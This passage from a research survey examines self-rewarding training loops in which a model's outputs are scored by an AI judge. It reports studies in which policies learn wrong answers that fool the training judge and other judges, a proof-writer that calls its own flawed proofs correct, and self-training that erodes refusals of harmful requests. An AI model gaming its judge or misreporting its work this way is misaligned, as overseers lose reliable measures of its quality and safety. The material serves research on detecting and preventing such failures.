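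Song and colleagues suspect that a loss of diversity causes the stall. Their evidence is pass@k, the share of questions on which at least one of k answers is correct. Over the rounds, pass@k rose when k was small but fell when k was large. The policy had become more reliable on questions it could usually solve, but it no longer found correct answers to some questions it had previously solved only rarely.

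This loss barely changes average accuracy. If a model has a 5% chance of answering a hard question correctly, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 64 samples is correct. If training lowers the 5% to 0.1%, accuracy on that question falls by only about five percentage points, but the chance that at least one of 64 samples is correct falls to 6%.

Majority voting should be especially prone to this, because it doesn't reward a rare correct answer and its only information is how the answers differ. A prompted judge can at least recognize a correct answer that appears once in 128 attempts. Combining several kinds of check can also help. For a 72-billion-parameter model, Song and colleagues found gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 percentage points with three individual checks, and 3.65 when an answer had to pass all three. They measured this before any training, so it shows that a combined judge starts with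 a larger advantage but not whether that advantage lasts for more rounds.

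## Experiments with a hidden true score

Researchers found many of the failures described so far only because they had correct answers, or a stronger model's verdicts, that the training loop never used. Some researchers design experiments around such a hidden check to test whether the judge's score and true quality rise together.

### A pass rate of 94% with 20% accuracy

The self-judging experiment in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* used GSM8K. In each of two rounds, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and scored them from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct answer. DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had scored 0.5 or higher over those it had scored lower. The hidden check tested the model on 1,319 other questions by comparing its final answers with the known solutions.

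Averaged over three runs, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy remained at about 20%. In longer runs of five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy stayed flat.

Judge drift does not explain the rise. On a sample of the test questions, the original judge accepted 65% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 89% after. Because the judge was the same both times, the wrong answers had become more convincing. After training, the accepted wrong answers were tidy and shorter on average than before, but they contained arithmetic errors.

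A control run rewarded correct answers instead of answers the judge passed, with everything else unchanged. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points. The gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed, so DPO itself did not cause the larger change seen when the judge's approval was rewarded.

The result also depends on chance. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in three of five runs, with no significant change in accuracy. In the other two runs, the pass rate did not rise. A single run in which the pass rate does not rise is therefore weak evidence that a loop is safe.

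### How large the gap can get

Let *a* be the policy's accuracy, *f* the judge's false-positive rate, and *m* its false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge passes a(1 − m) of all answers correctly and (1 − a)f wrongly. Subtracting the accuracy from this total gives the gap:

gap = (1 − a)f − am.

Before training, *a* was 0.209, *f* was 0.651 and *m* was about 0.036, so the gap was about 0.51 (0.515 − 0.008). Most of the final gap of 0.74 existed from the start because the judge was already lenient and the policy was usually wrong.

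Since *f* cannot exceed 1 and *m* cannot be negative, the gap is at most 1 − a. A judge can therefore overrate a policy by up to 80 percentage points if the policy is right 20% of the time, but by no more than 10 if it is right 90% of the time. This is only an upper bound, and a loop may not get close to it.

The judge can be inaccurate even when the gap is small, because its two kinds of error can cancel out. If half of the answers are correct and the judge misgrades 30% of the correct answers and 30% of the incorrect ones, the gap is zero.

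In the main experiment, the models had to answer without reasoning first, which kept their accuracy low. When they could reason first, they started at 76% to 88% accuracy, and the gap after training was only about 0.09 to 0.13. The judge was still poor at spotting errors. In one of these runs, it accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, but by then few answers were wrong.

Wrong answers reappear on harder tasks. On recent programming problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that could reason freely wrote 16 programs for each problem and judged them itself. The gap was 0.20 for a single program. Selecting the judge's favourite of the 16 raised the gap to 0.59 without any training, while the share of programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. The policies in these experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, and a stronger model would be vulnerable mainly on problems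 that it still often gets wrong.

### Errors that convince other judges

A natural defence is to have a different model check the answers, so the paper gave the Qwen3-4B policy's wrong answers to judges that were not used in its training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65% | 91% |
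| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

The figures in the table come from the panel's best run. Across all three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers after training. In its best run it accepted 55%, only slightly less than Llama alone. If the three judges' errors had been independent, it would have accepted about 47%.

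With the panel as the reward, the share of wrong answers that it accepted rose from 41% to 73%. For Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, the share rose from 56% to 85%. Satisfying three judges at once seems to have pushed the policy towards errors that also convince a fourth. The judges could solve the problems, since Qwen3-4B rejected nearly all of these answers when it had to give its own answer first.

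### Stronger policies and better judges

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found the same divergence in a much more capable model that could reason privately before answering. They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen and gave eight verdicts on each solution. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

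On problems outside the training set, the policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising, so a developer without the true answers could not have known when to stop. A control trained on true answers reached 77.3%. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell throughout. Since the judge was frozen, its accuracy on current outputs fell only because the outputs changed.

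Kenton and colleagues also trained the policy to criticize its own solutions before the judge ruled on them. This raised the peak to 74.7% and made it last much longer. But the critic needed a word limit, because without one it learned to win by writing at length.

A hidden score sometimes rises with the reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) kept a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, out of training and used its scores as the standard. Policies trained against non-reasoning judges hacked them severely. With reasoning judges, the larger model's scores also rose, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. This is encouraging, but because the standard was itself a model, the policy may have either improved or found a strategy that scored well with both judges, as happened with the panel.

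*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a clearer counterexample because it checked the reward against true answers. Its judge gives a probability that an answer is correct, adjusted to match how often such answers are correct. Over 25,600 answers from Qwen3-1.7B in each run, the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. The ordinary judge also scored answers too low, by 0.09 to 0.13 on average. The comparison therefore shows that calibration made the reward more accurate, but not that it would stop a policy from exploiting a lenient judge.

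### A toy world with 4,096 outputs

Experiments with language models can only sample a policy's outputs. *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026), a post on a personal blog, uses a set of possible outputs small enough to list completely. Each output is a sequence of four symbols from an alphabet of eight, so there are 4,096 possible outputs, each with a fixed true score. The policy and the judge are small neural networks. The judge's scores partly agree with the true scores at the start, and the judge then learns alongside the policy.

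In the baseline, the policy improved sharply in the first round and then almost stopped improving. By the third round it was producing nearly the same output every time. The judge kept scoring the policy's outputs higher, while its agreement with true quality fell. Sarr then tested different ways for the judge to learn, averaging the results for each version over five runs.

| Judge | Policy's true quality at the end | Judge's correlation with true quality |
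|---|---|---|
| Trained alongside the policy (baseline) | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Frozen | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Average of several judges | 1.75 | 0.48 |
| Reset at intervals | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| Updated once per ten policy updates | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| Updated slowly and corrected with some true scores | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| Anchored to the true scores throughout | 2.21 | 0.99 |

The frozen judge could not drift, and its correlation with true quality stayed far above the baseline's, yet the policy ended up only 0.02 better. Drift alone therefore does not explain the plateau. The policy produced much better outputs with the anchored judge, so the toy world did not set the limit either.

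That leaves the combination of a flawed judge and a policy that settles too early. Once the policy produces almost the same output every time, even a better judge has little to choose from. Sarr attributes the success of slower updates to the judge staying accurate for longer, so that the policy keeps exploring under better guidance. But a frozen judge is the extreme case of slow updating, and it did much worse than a judge updated every ten steps. Sarr suggests that a frozen judge cannot adapt in ways the policy may need, but the experiment did not test this.

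The correlation column also predicts policy quality poorly. Three of the judges ended with a correlation of 0.72, while the quality of their policies ranged from 1.61 to 1.98. A correlation across all possible outputs resembles fixed-set accuracy, but policy quality depends on whether the judge can rank the outputs the policy might produce next.

The differences between the middle rows are uncertain. One of the five baseline runs got stuck at a much worse solution, which lowered the baseline average. Averaging several judges mainly prevented such bad runs and did not raise the best result. Sarr also tried several settings for most methods and reports the best of each. The experiment does not involve language, so it can show that a mechanism is possible but not how strong it would be in a language model.

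### Fresh labels from outside the loop

Loops behave very differently when the judge receives new outside labels each round. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human annotators, so its scores defined true quality. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the judge, a smaller reward model, had 70 million.

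In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and the large model chose the better one. The researchers trained a new judge on the choices from all rounds so far. They then reset the policy to its original state and trained it against the new judge.

In the first round, the true score rose, then fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the true score stayed positive even at high divergence, and the judge's scores tracked it much more closely. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

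Part of this improvement came from more data, since the last judge was trained on four times as many comparisons as the first. But a judge trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons, the same number used for the first-round judge, also did much better than that judge, so recent labels helped too.

The reason is that exploiting an error makes it common, and common errors are easy to correct if someone else labels them. In the invented example, polished errors grew from 10% to 48% of the policy's outputs, or from about 100 to 480 in a batch of 1,000. If the judge labels the second batch, it accepts 61% of the polished errors, and training reinforces them again. If an outside labeller catches them, the next judge can be trained on almost five times as many examples of the exploited fault as the first batch contained. In the earlier equation for errors across rounds, outside labels lower *a*,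 the share of an error that survives each round.

This depends on the labeller recognizing the errors. The large reward model could not be wrong in this experiment, but human annotators may miss the same polished errors that the judge misses.

When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy instead of resetting it, the policy overoptimized in the second round. Its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even though the judge was trained on new labels. They attribute this to the policy's loss of variety, the same problem as in the toy world. Self-rewarding loops have no outside labels, and they usually lack the protection of a reset too, because they continue from the latest policy.

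### Losses that the average hides

True accuracy can look good even when a model has stopped answering a whole category of questions. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know" when unsure. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B could correctly name 187 of 270 capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Empire. Among the 750 training questions, it correctly answered only twelve about such capitals, and a strict AI judge rejected eleven of those answers.

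After training, the model refused to name 98% of the 187 capitals, although none of those questions had appeared in training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused, so training had not erased its knowledge of those capitals. They confirmed the cause by changing only the twelve verdicts by hand. With a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did, this change raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%.

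The overall figures did not reveal the problem. Per 100 new questions, models trained with strict judges withheld 25.5 answers they knew, while models that abstained equally often but were trained with random rejections withheld 26.6. A majority vote of five judges did not help either, because all five had the same doubt about former states.

Answers that a judge wrongly accepted had little effect on other questions. But in the GSM8K experiment, the policy's errors became more convincing on new questions too, probably because a false fact fits only one question, while a convincing way of writing out a wrong calculation works for many.

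### Refusals and other safety behaviour

Most judges in self-training do not score refusals of harmful requests. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured several kinds of safety behaviour before and after such training. Some of their models came from Absolute Zero, a method in which a model writes coding tasks for itself and a program checks its solutions. Every model they tested became less safe. The models specialized in coding, for example, refused fewer requests for risky code. When they repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the models every ten, safety declined gradually. This could happen even if the program checked every solution correctly, because nothing in the training checked whether the model should have written the code.

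Several of those models had received little safety training. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, started with three small models that had been tuned to follow instructions and that refused at least 96% of harmful requests. They trained these models for 500 steps with EVOL-RL, which rewards majority answers and novelty on reasoning problems.

| Model | Harmful requests refused before | Harmful requests refused after |
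|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 98.7% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 96.2% | 72.1% |

Reasoning scores rose in the same runs. Most of the drop in refusals came in the first 200 steps, and Absolute Zero produced a similar pattern.

Adding a safety score to the reward slowed the decline but reduced the gains in reasoning. Penalizing changes to the internal features that drive refusals, less than 2% of the total, worked better. The refusal rate stayed above 95% and reasoning improved as much as without the penalty, although a model could also refuse up to 18% of harmless requests.

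Other results suggest that self-training does not always have this effect. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Khattar, Rashid and colleagues trained five small models on competition mathematics with majority-vote rewards for 250 steps. They measured how often jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, produced a harmful answer. On most tests the rate changed by no more than three percentage points, and the largest change was a fall from 35% to 5%. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) likewise reports that training on automatically checkable answers improved reasoning without weakening safety.

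The studies are hard to compare because Khattar and colleagues trained for half as many steps as Liu, Fu and Ho, left out the novelty reward, and counted harmful answers to jailbreaks instead of refusals of plain requests. The training questions also matter. When Khattar and colleagues added 50 harmless instructions to the mathematics problems, jailbreaks became more successful against all three models they tested. They suggest that rewarding a model for following instructions also makes it more willing to follow harmful ones.

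When they added harmful prompts instead, majority voting usually reinforced whatever the model already tended to do. For one model, the attack success rate fell from 22% to 10% on a set of jailbreaks it had mostly resisted, and rose from 82% to 94% on a set that had mostly worked. Majority voting thus affects refusals much as it affects answers to mathematics problems.

Safety can erode even in a loop without a judge. In recursive self-distillation, a model answers a prompt that includes an extra cue, learns to give the same answer without the cue, and becomes the teacher for the next round. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, did this with 20 harmful requests, using the word "Excellent" as the cue. The original models complied with none of the requests.

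Compliance with other harmful requests rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 14B, while performance on mathematics and instruction-following stayed intact. These figures come from the point in training where the models were least safe but still coherent. Randomly chosen harmless prompts did not have this effect, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues could find harmless prompts that did. Among the Qwen3 models, the effect grew with size up to the largest tested, which had 32 billion parameters.

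They suspect that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words of an answer, and that each round trains the model to reproduce this change before the cue adds to it again. Suppose the cue multiplies the odds of starting with a compliant phrase by 1.5, and training copies the change exactly. Odds of 1 to 1,000 would become about even after 17 rounds. But in the first round, the probability would rise only from 0.10% to 0.15%, which a test of a few hundred requests would almost certainly miss.

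## Loops in which the judge kept up

In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, retraining the judge worked because a larger model supplied new labels for the latest policy's answers. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 also retrain the judge along with the policy, but with fewer outside labels. Some reportedly improved over more rounds than plain self-rewarding usually did. How well they support the assumption that the judge improves depends largely on where its new labels come from, because training a judge only on its own verdicts provides no way to identify the wrong ones.

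### Labels from the way an answer was made

*J-Zero* reports one of the longest runs of improvement. Its problem-setter and solver start as copies of the same base model, and its judge is a separate reward model. Each round has three stages:

- The problem-setter trains to write tasks on which the solver gets low scores, with penalties for repetitive or malformed tasks.
- The solver trains on the tasks where the judge's scores for its answers vary most.
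- The judge trains on about 500 new pairs of answers, each with a label for the better one.

The judge does not choose these labels, since its own choices could reinforce its biases. In half of the pairs, the solver's answer counts as better than the problem-setter's answer to the same task, because only the solver has trained to give good answers. In the other half, the problem-setter splits a task into three to five subtasks, the solver answers each one, and the problem-setter combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than the solver's direct answer, following the central premise of iterated amplification.

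The solver, which started from Qwen3-4B-Base, improved in all ten rounds of the experiment. R-Zero, which uses majority votes, and G-Zero, which has no judge, also generate their own tasks, but both peaked at round two. The table gives the best checkpoint for each method, with scores averaged over eleven tests with checkable answers and three open-ended ones.

| Method | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks | Overall |
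|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.91 | 9.58 | 27.25 |
| G-Zero | 47.41 | 10.89 | 29.15 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 | 31.15 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 | 34.54 |
| J-Zero, judge trained only on solver against problem-setter | 53.20 | 18.71 | 35.95 |
| J-Zero, judge trained only on assembled against direct answers | 53.68 | 19.55 | 36.62 |
| J-Zero in full | 54.38 | 20.81 | 37.59 |

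In this comparison, the solver gained 7.3 points with a frozen judge, enough to finish ahead of both rivals. Training the judge added another 3.05 points and helped particularly on open-ended tasks.

The benefit also varied with the models. When Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct served as both problem-setter and solver, the full system gained only 1.1 points over the starting model. With a judge of 3 billion parameters instead of 8 billion, judge training added 1.66 points. When the judges were frozen, the smaller one produced a better solver than the larger one, with an overall score of 35.82 against 34.54. This fits poorly with the paper's explanation that the solver stalls at the frozen judge's ceiling, since the smaller judge would presumably have the lower ceiling.

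### How often the constructed labels were right

The paper checked its labels by asking Claude Opus 4.8, which took no part in training, to compare the two answers in each pair. Claude saw each pair in both orders, and ties were dropped. At first, Claude preferred the solver's answer over the problem-setter's answer 87.9% of the time, but this fell to about 66% in later rounds. The paper attributes the fall to harder tasks, which neither model answers well.

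The assembled answers won only 21.1% of comparisons with direct answers in the first round, and their win rate stayed below 50% until the fourth, so most of these labels were wrong for the first three rounds. Splitting a task helps only once the solver can handle the parts reliably. The win rate later reached 70% to 80%.

Judge training used equal numbers of the two kinds of pair, so only about 55% of the first-round labels agreed with Claude, barely better than chance. By the later rounds, about 70% agreed.

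These poor early labels did no visible damage. On RM-Bench, a standard test for reward models, the judge's accuracy rose steadily from 92.61% to 93.95%. The gain came from the hardest pairs, in which the better answer has the plainer style. Accuracy rose from 85.08% to 89.85% on those pairs and fell by less than a percentage point on the easiest ones. This is encouraging because a judge that favours polished answers is easy to exploit. The small amount of judge training in each round may have limited the harm from wrong labels.

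These figures measure fixed-set accuracy. Claude checked the labels that the judge trained on, but not the judge's verdicts on the solver's answers. The solver's continued improvement is therefore the experiment's only evidence about current-output accuracy, and it is indirect.

J-Zero relied on two things from outside the loop, although the paper describes the method as needing no external data. The judge was an existing reward model, already trained on preference data that people and AI had prepared together. The researchers also used test scores to end each run, stopping when the average on either group of tests began to fall and reporting the checkpoint from just before the decline. They applied this rule to every method, so it did not obviously favour J-Zero, but a developer without such tests would not know when to stop.

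An earlier system from Meta, Self-Taught Evaluators (2024), also constructed its labels. It paired an answer to a prompt with an answer to a slightly altered version of that prompt, and labeled the second answer worse because it was likely to suit the original prompt less well. A model judged each pair, and the next round trained it on its written reasoning from the cases where its verdict matched the label. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters improved from 75.4% to 88.3% on RewardBench. But this loop trained only a judge, while J-Zero's judge had the harder task of improving as a policy adapted to its weaknesses.

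### New criteria, old rankings

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* keeps the labels the same and changes the judge's criteria. The judge has two parts. A generator reads several of the policy's answers to one prompt and writes yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight. A frozen model then applies every criterion to every answer, and an answer's score is the weighted share of the criteria that it meets.

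In one example, two answers gave estimates of a hurricane's angular momentum, and one estimate was based on an implausibly fast rotation. The untrained generator produced questions about whether each answer used the correct formula and showed its steps. Both did, so both scored 15 points. After training, the generator's questions included how each answer arrived at the storm's mass, radius and rotation. The better answer then scored 53 points and the other scored 24.

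The generator earns part of its reward by writing criteria that divide the policy's current answers. If a share v of the answers meets a criterion, this part of the reward is v(1 − v), which is highest when v is one half. It needs no labels, but it doesn't measure which answers are better. Swapping every yes and no would reverse the ranking and leave this part of the reward unchanged.

The rest of the reward uses Nectar, an existing dataset with seven ranked answers to each prompt, to establish which answers the criteria should favor. The generator sees only the policy's current answers, but its criteria must also rank the Nectar answers correctly. The judge can therefore adapt to new outputs without anyone labelling them, as long as criteria that rank the Nectar answers correctly also rank the new ones correctly.

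Averaged over six tests of judging, the untrained generator identified the best answer 37.8% of the time.

| Training of the generator | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 37.8% |
| Rewarded only for matching the rankings | 52.7% |
| Rewarded only for dividing the current answers | 56.9% |
| Both rewards | 58.1% |

The reward without labels produced a large gain (third row), but part of it comes from giving different scores to answers that previously tied, rather than from learning what makes an answer good. These tests count a tie as an error, and the untrained generator produced many ties. On one test with two answers per question, it scored 36.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

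The paper also tested directly whether the judge has to keep up with the policy. After one round of training for both, the researchers trained the generator further on answers from either the updated policy or the original one. The updated policy's answers gave larger gains, while the original policy's answers sometimes made the judge worse. The researchers also trained the updated policy against either the old generator or the new one, and the new one produced the better policy on all four tests of open-ended answers. This is good evidence that a judge's training data can become outdated, but it covers only two rounds, and the judging tests measured accuracy on a fixed set.

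Tencent has since deployed a model trained with this method to handle all AI answers in WeChat Search. In a trial with live users, the model significantly increased searches, time spent and positive responses, although Tencent does not publish the figures. These results measure the policy's performance, not the judge's accuracy. The paper adds that, in production, newly ranked answers can readjust the judge as the goals change. This suggests that the old rankings alone are not expected to remain a sufficient guide.

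### Corrections from human experts

In *Verifine*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured the judge's accuracy on outputs from an updated policy, which the other two papers did not measure. Their main experiment concerns a driving model that takes camera images and an instruction, explains the situation and plans a path.

The judge checks whether the planned action follows the instruction and is safe, and whether the explanation matches the images, covers everything relevant and identifies the causes correctly. Claude Opus 5 applies these criteria, and a model with 2 billion parameters learns to reproduce its verdicts about 300 times faster, which is fast enough to use them as a training reward.

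The system selects some of the latest policy's outputs for human experts to score when the policy stops improving on a fixed set of scenarios, or when the judge's scores rise without matching progress on that set. An AI agent then revises the judge's criteria to fit the experts' scores. If the judge's scores still differ from the experts', the experts can correct the judge, clarify a criterion or change their own scores. Over the first two rounds, the experts scored outputs from 612 driving scenarios.

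Experts who revise their scores in discussion with the agent may adopt the judge's mistakes. To guard against this, a separate group of annotators scored the test cases without seeing the judge's verdicts, and those scores then stayed fixed.

On test cases from the original policy, the first judge's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with human scores. On difficult cases from the updated policy, the correlation was only 0.07, so the judge was almost useless there. After the corrections, the second judge reached 0.74 on the same difficult cases.

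The drop to 0.07 probably exaggerates how much the judge's accuracy declined overall. The selection of difficult cases favoured new failures and cases where the judge disagreed with people, so they were not a random sample of the policy's outputs. They show that the judge had a serious blind spot, but not how common such cases were. The recovery to 0.74 is easier to interpret because both judges were tested on the same cases.

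Better judging also led to a better policy. The next table shows the policy's explanation scores, from 0 to 100, given by a separate judge that had access to human-checked explanations and never changed. One version of the experiment used a random sample of training scenarios, and in the other the current judge helped to select them. The last column gives the average distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took.

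| Judge used in training | Explanation score, random scenarios | Explanation score, selected scenarios | Path error, selected scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 60.56 | 60.56 | 2.139 m |
| First | 58.71 | 67.30 | 2.177 m |
| Second | 65.32 | 70.59 | 2.139 m |
| Third | 68.53 | 71.61 | 2.117 m |

The column for random scenarios isolates the effect of using each judge as a reward. Training against the first judge made the explanations slightly worse than no training, while training against the second and third improved them. Each policy started from the same base model and trained for the same number of steps, so extra training cannot explain the difference. The human corrections also mattered, since Claude Opus 5's correlation with human scores rose from 0.67 to 0.85 after the revisions, with no change to the underlying model.

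There are two reasons for caution. The model's explanations of its driving improved much more than its planned paths, whose error barely changed. The reward did not include path error, but the result still shows that a judge can keep up on one aspect of quality while another stays flat. Each round also restarted from the base model, so flaws in one policy did not carry over directly to the next. It remains unclear whether the judge could keep up with a policy that continued from its previous version.

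The same approach worked in robot navigation, where the judge only selected training examples and did not supply a reward. The explanation score rose from 68.09 to 77.59.

### Proofs that need more checking

Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders can see self-improvement inside the leading AI companies only through what those companies publish. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is one of the more detailed accounts. It describes a judge for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, which a formal proof checker cannot read.

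Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, a sound proof with minor errors 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. The team then trained the judge to list a proof's faults and predict its score. The judge could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing its faults, so the team trained a second model, again on expert ratings, to check whether the reported faults were real.

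Adding this check to the judge's reward raised the average quality of its analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scores less accurate. But the quality ratings came from the checking model itself, so the increase may partly reflect the judge learning to write analyses which that model rates highly.

The team then trained a proof-writer to earn high scores from the judge. At first, the proof-writer tended to call its own proofs correct even when the judge easily found faults. About a quarter of its reward therefore came from assessing its own proof accurately and on good grounds.

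As the proofs improved, their errors became subtler and took experts longer to find. The team's answer was to spend more computation on checking and use the result as a label for the next judge:

1. The judge analyses the same proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, several further checks vote on whether the fault is real.
3. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score hold up, the proof receives that score.
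4. If no analysis finds a real fault, the proof counts as correct.
5. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

If a single analysis has a 10% chance of spotting a particular error, 64 independent analyses have a 99.9% chance of finding it. One confirmed finding can therefore teach the next judge to recognize an error that the current judge usually misses. But if each analysis has only a 0.1% chance, all 64 will miss the error 94% of the time. The flawed proof will then count as correct, and the next judge will train on that mistake. A "flawed" label is more trustworthy than a "correct" one because it rests on a specific fault that another check can confirm.

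In the last two rounds, these automatic labels replaced human scoring completely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels "aligned well with expert judgments" but do not give the rate of agreement.

The strongest evidence for the final judge comes from mathematics competitions. Experts assessed the model's best proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also earned 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. When the model fully solved a problem, its proof had passed all 64 of its own checks. On the other problems, it usually identified real faults in its proofs. The experts were outside the loop and assessed current outputs, but the assessment covers only 24 problems.

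For some other results, including a comparison with rival models, the team relied on the final judge's own scores. Those scores would miss any error that the proof-writer had learned to hide from the judge. The published results show that the final judge was good, but not how much the updates contributed, because they do not give the judge's accuracy in each round or compare the system with one that kept an earlier judge.

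Moonshot's 2025 report on its Kimi K2 model describes another source of labels. The model acts as a critic, comparing its own answers on open-ended tasks, and the developers keep updating the critic with results from tasks that a program can check. The method assumes that skill at judging checkable answers carries over to judging qualities such as writing style. That is plausible for some errors, such as faulty reasoning, but correct mathematics answers contain little information about what makes a good story.

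### Training a judge to agree with itself

*SERL*, by Ou, Zheng and colleagues, takes the opposite approach and uses no outside labels. It is unrelated to the majority-vote method with almost the same name. Qwen3-8B writes four answers to a prompt and compares every pair four times, swapping the order in half of the comparisons. An answer's reward is its share of wins. The model also earns a reward as judge whenever one of its verdicts agrees with the overall ranking.

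On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, the length-controlled win rate rose from 52.37% to 59.90%. Without the reward for consistent judging, it reached only 54.50%, so this reward accounted for most of the gain. But the experiments measured how good the answers were, not how often the judge was right.

Like majority voting, rewarding agreement can reinforce shared biases as well as correct verdicts, and the experiments include two examples. When the team stopped swapping the order of answers, the judge began to prefer whichever came second. Without a separate length control, the average summary grew from about 600 to more than 1,000 tokens within a few dozen steps. The team could correct these biases because it knew about them in advance.

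### Where the labels came from

Running a program can also supply labels for a judge. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), a critic reads the source code of a web page and predicts which of the user's requirements the page meets. The system then opens the page in a browser and rewards the critic for correct predictions. Later in training, the critic also earns a reward if its advice leads to a better page. A proof checker could train a judge of formal proofs in the same way, but the loop does not need a learned judge if the checker can score every output itself.

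| Source of the judge's new labels | Systems | How a label can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Running a program | *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, Kimi K2 | The program checks only part of what the designer wants |
| New human scores | Zhou and colleagues, and Shao and colleagues in the early rounds | People miss the same errors as the judge |
| Existing rankings | *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* | The ranked answers no longer resemble the policy's |
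| How the answers were made | *J-Zero*, Self-Taught Evaluators | The method that should give the better answer gives the worse one |
| The judge's own verdicts | *SERL*, and Shao and colleagues in the last two rounds | The judge makes the same mistake every time |

The table is ordered roughly from the most independent labels to the least. Chen and colleagues find that, across the research they surveyed, self-improvement is stronger where the evaluation signal is more reliable. The table alone is not enough to confirm this, because the systems also differ in models, tasks and length of training.

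The best evidence for an improving judge comes from loops that had outside help. Zhou and colleagues' judge recovered on new outputs after human corrections. J-Zero's judge improved on a fixed test over ten rounds, but it had started as a capable reward model. DeepSeek's judge could label its own training data only after learning from experts. In none of these systems did a judge start without outside preferences and become reliable through the loop alone.

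*RLVP* (2026) compares two of these sources. In one setting, every attempt by the policy failed, so it had to learn from penalties for breaking a rule along the way. Training succeeded in every run when a program checked the rule, but the policy learned nothing when a copy of it acted as critic. The critic caught every violation but also raised false alarms about 6% of the time. A frozen critic failed in the same way, so the paper attributes the failure to the false alarms rather than to any change in the critic during training.

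## How to detect a judge that is getting worse

On difficult driving scenarios, the first judge's scores in *Verifine* had almost no correlation with human scores, and the developers knew this only because experts had scored the updated policy's outputs. Expert scoring is expensive, so developers also look for cheaper signs that a judge is getting worse. The cheapest checks need only the training logs, while others need saved copies of the models, correct answers, or a judge that can solve the problems itself.

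### Warning signs in the training logs

Any training run can record the average reward, the KL divergence, the judge's scores and the variety of the policy's answers. A sudden change in any of these may mean the judge is failing, but it can also have a harmless cause.

| Sign | Possible fault | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward jumps | The policy has found an error that the judge accepts | The policy has learned a skill or an answer format |
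| KL divergence jumps | The outputs no longer resemble those the judge handles well | The task requires new kinds of output |
| Scores bunch near the maximum | The judge has become lenient | Most answers are now good |
| Answers become less varied | The policy repeats one trick | The policy has settled on the right answers |

These signs can also come too late. When majority-vote training collapsed in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, the reward and the KL divergence jumped just as accuracy began to fall, so an alarm on either would have stopped the run only once the collapse had begun.

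Answer length is no more dependable as a warning sign. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, the share of answers cut off at the length limit rose from 14% to between 40% and 44% in the three Gemma-3-12B runs that showed reward hacking, and ended at 12% and 23% in the two that did not. With Qwen3-4B, however, the wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter, so an alarm tuned to one model would have missed the problem in the other.

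A simple program can sometimes catch errors that an AI judge misses. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) compared a base model with two trained versions, one rewarded by software tests and the other by a strong AI judge. When the researchers generated new answers from the published models, both trained versions produced many programs with invalid syntax but kept high scores from AI judges. A syntax check reported beside the score would have exposed the problem, whatever its cause. The researchers could not identify the cause and do not attribute it to reward hacking.

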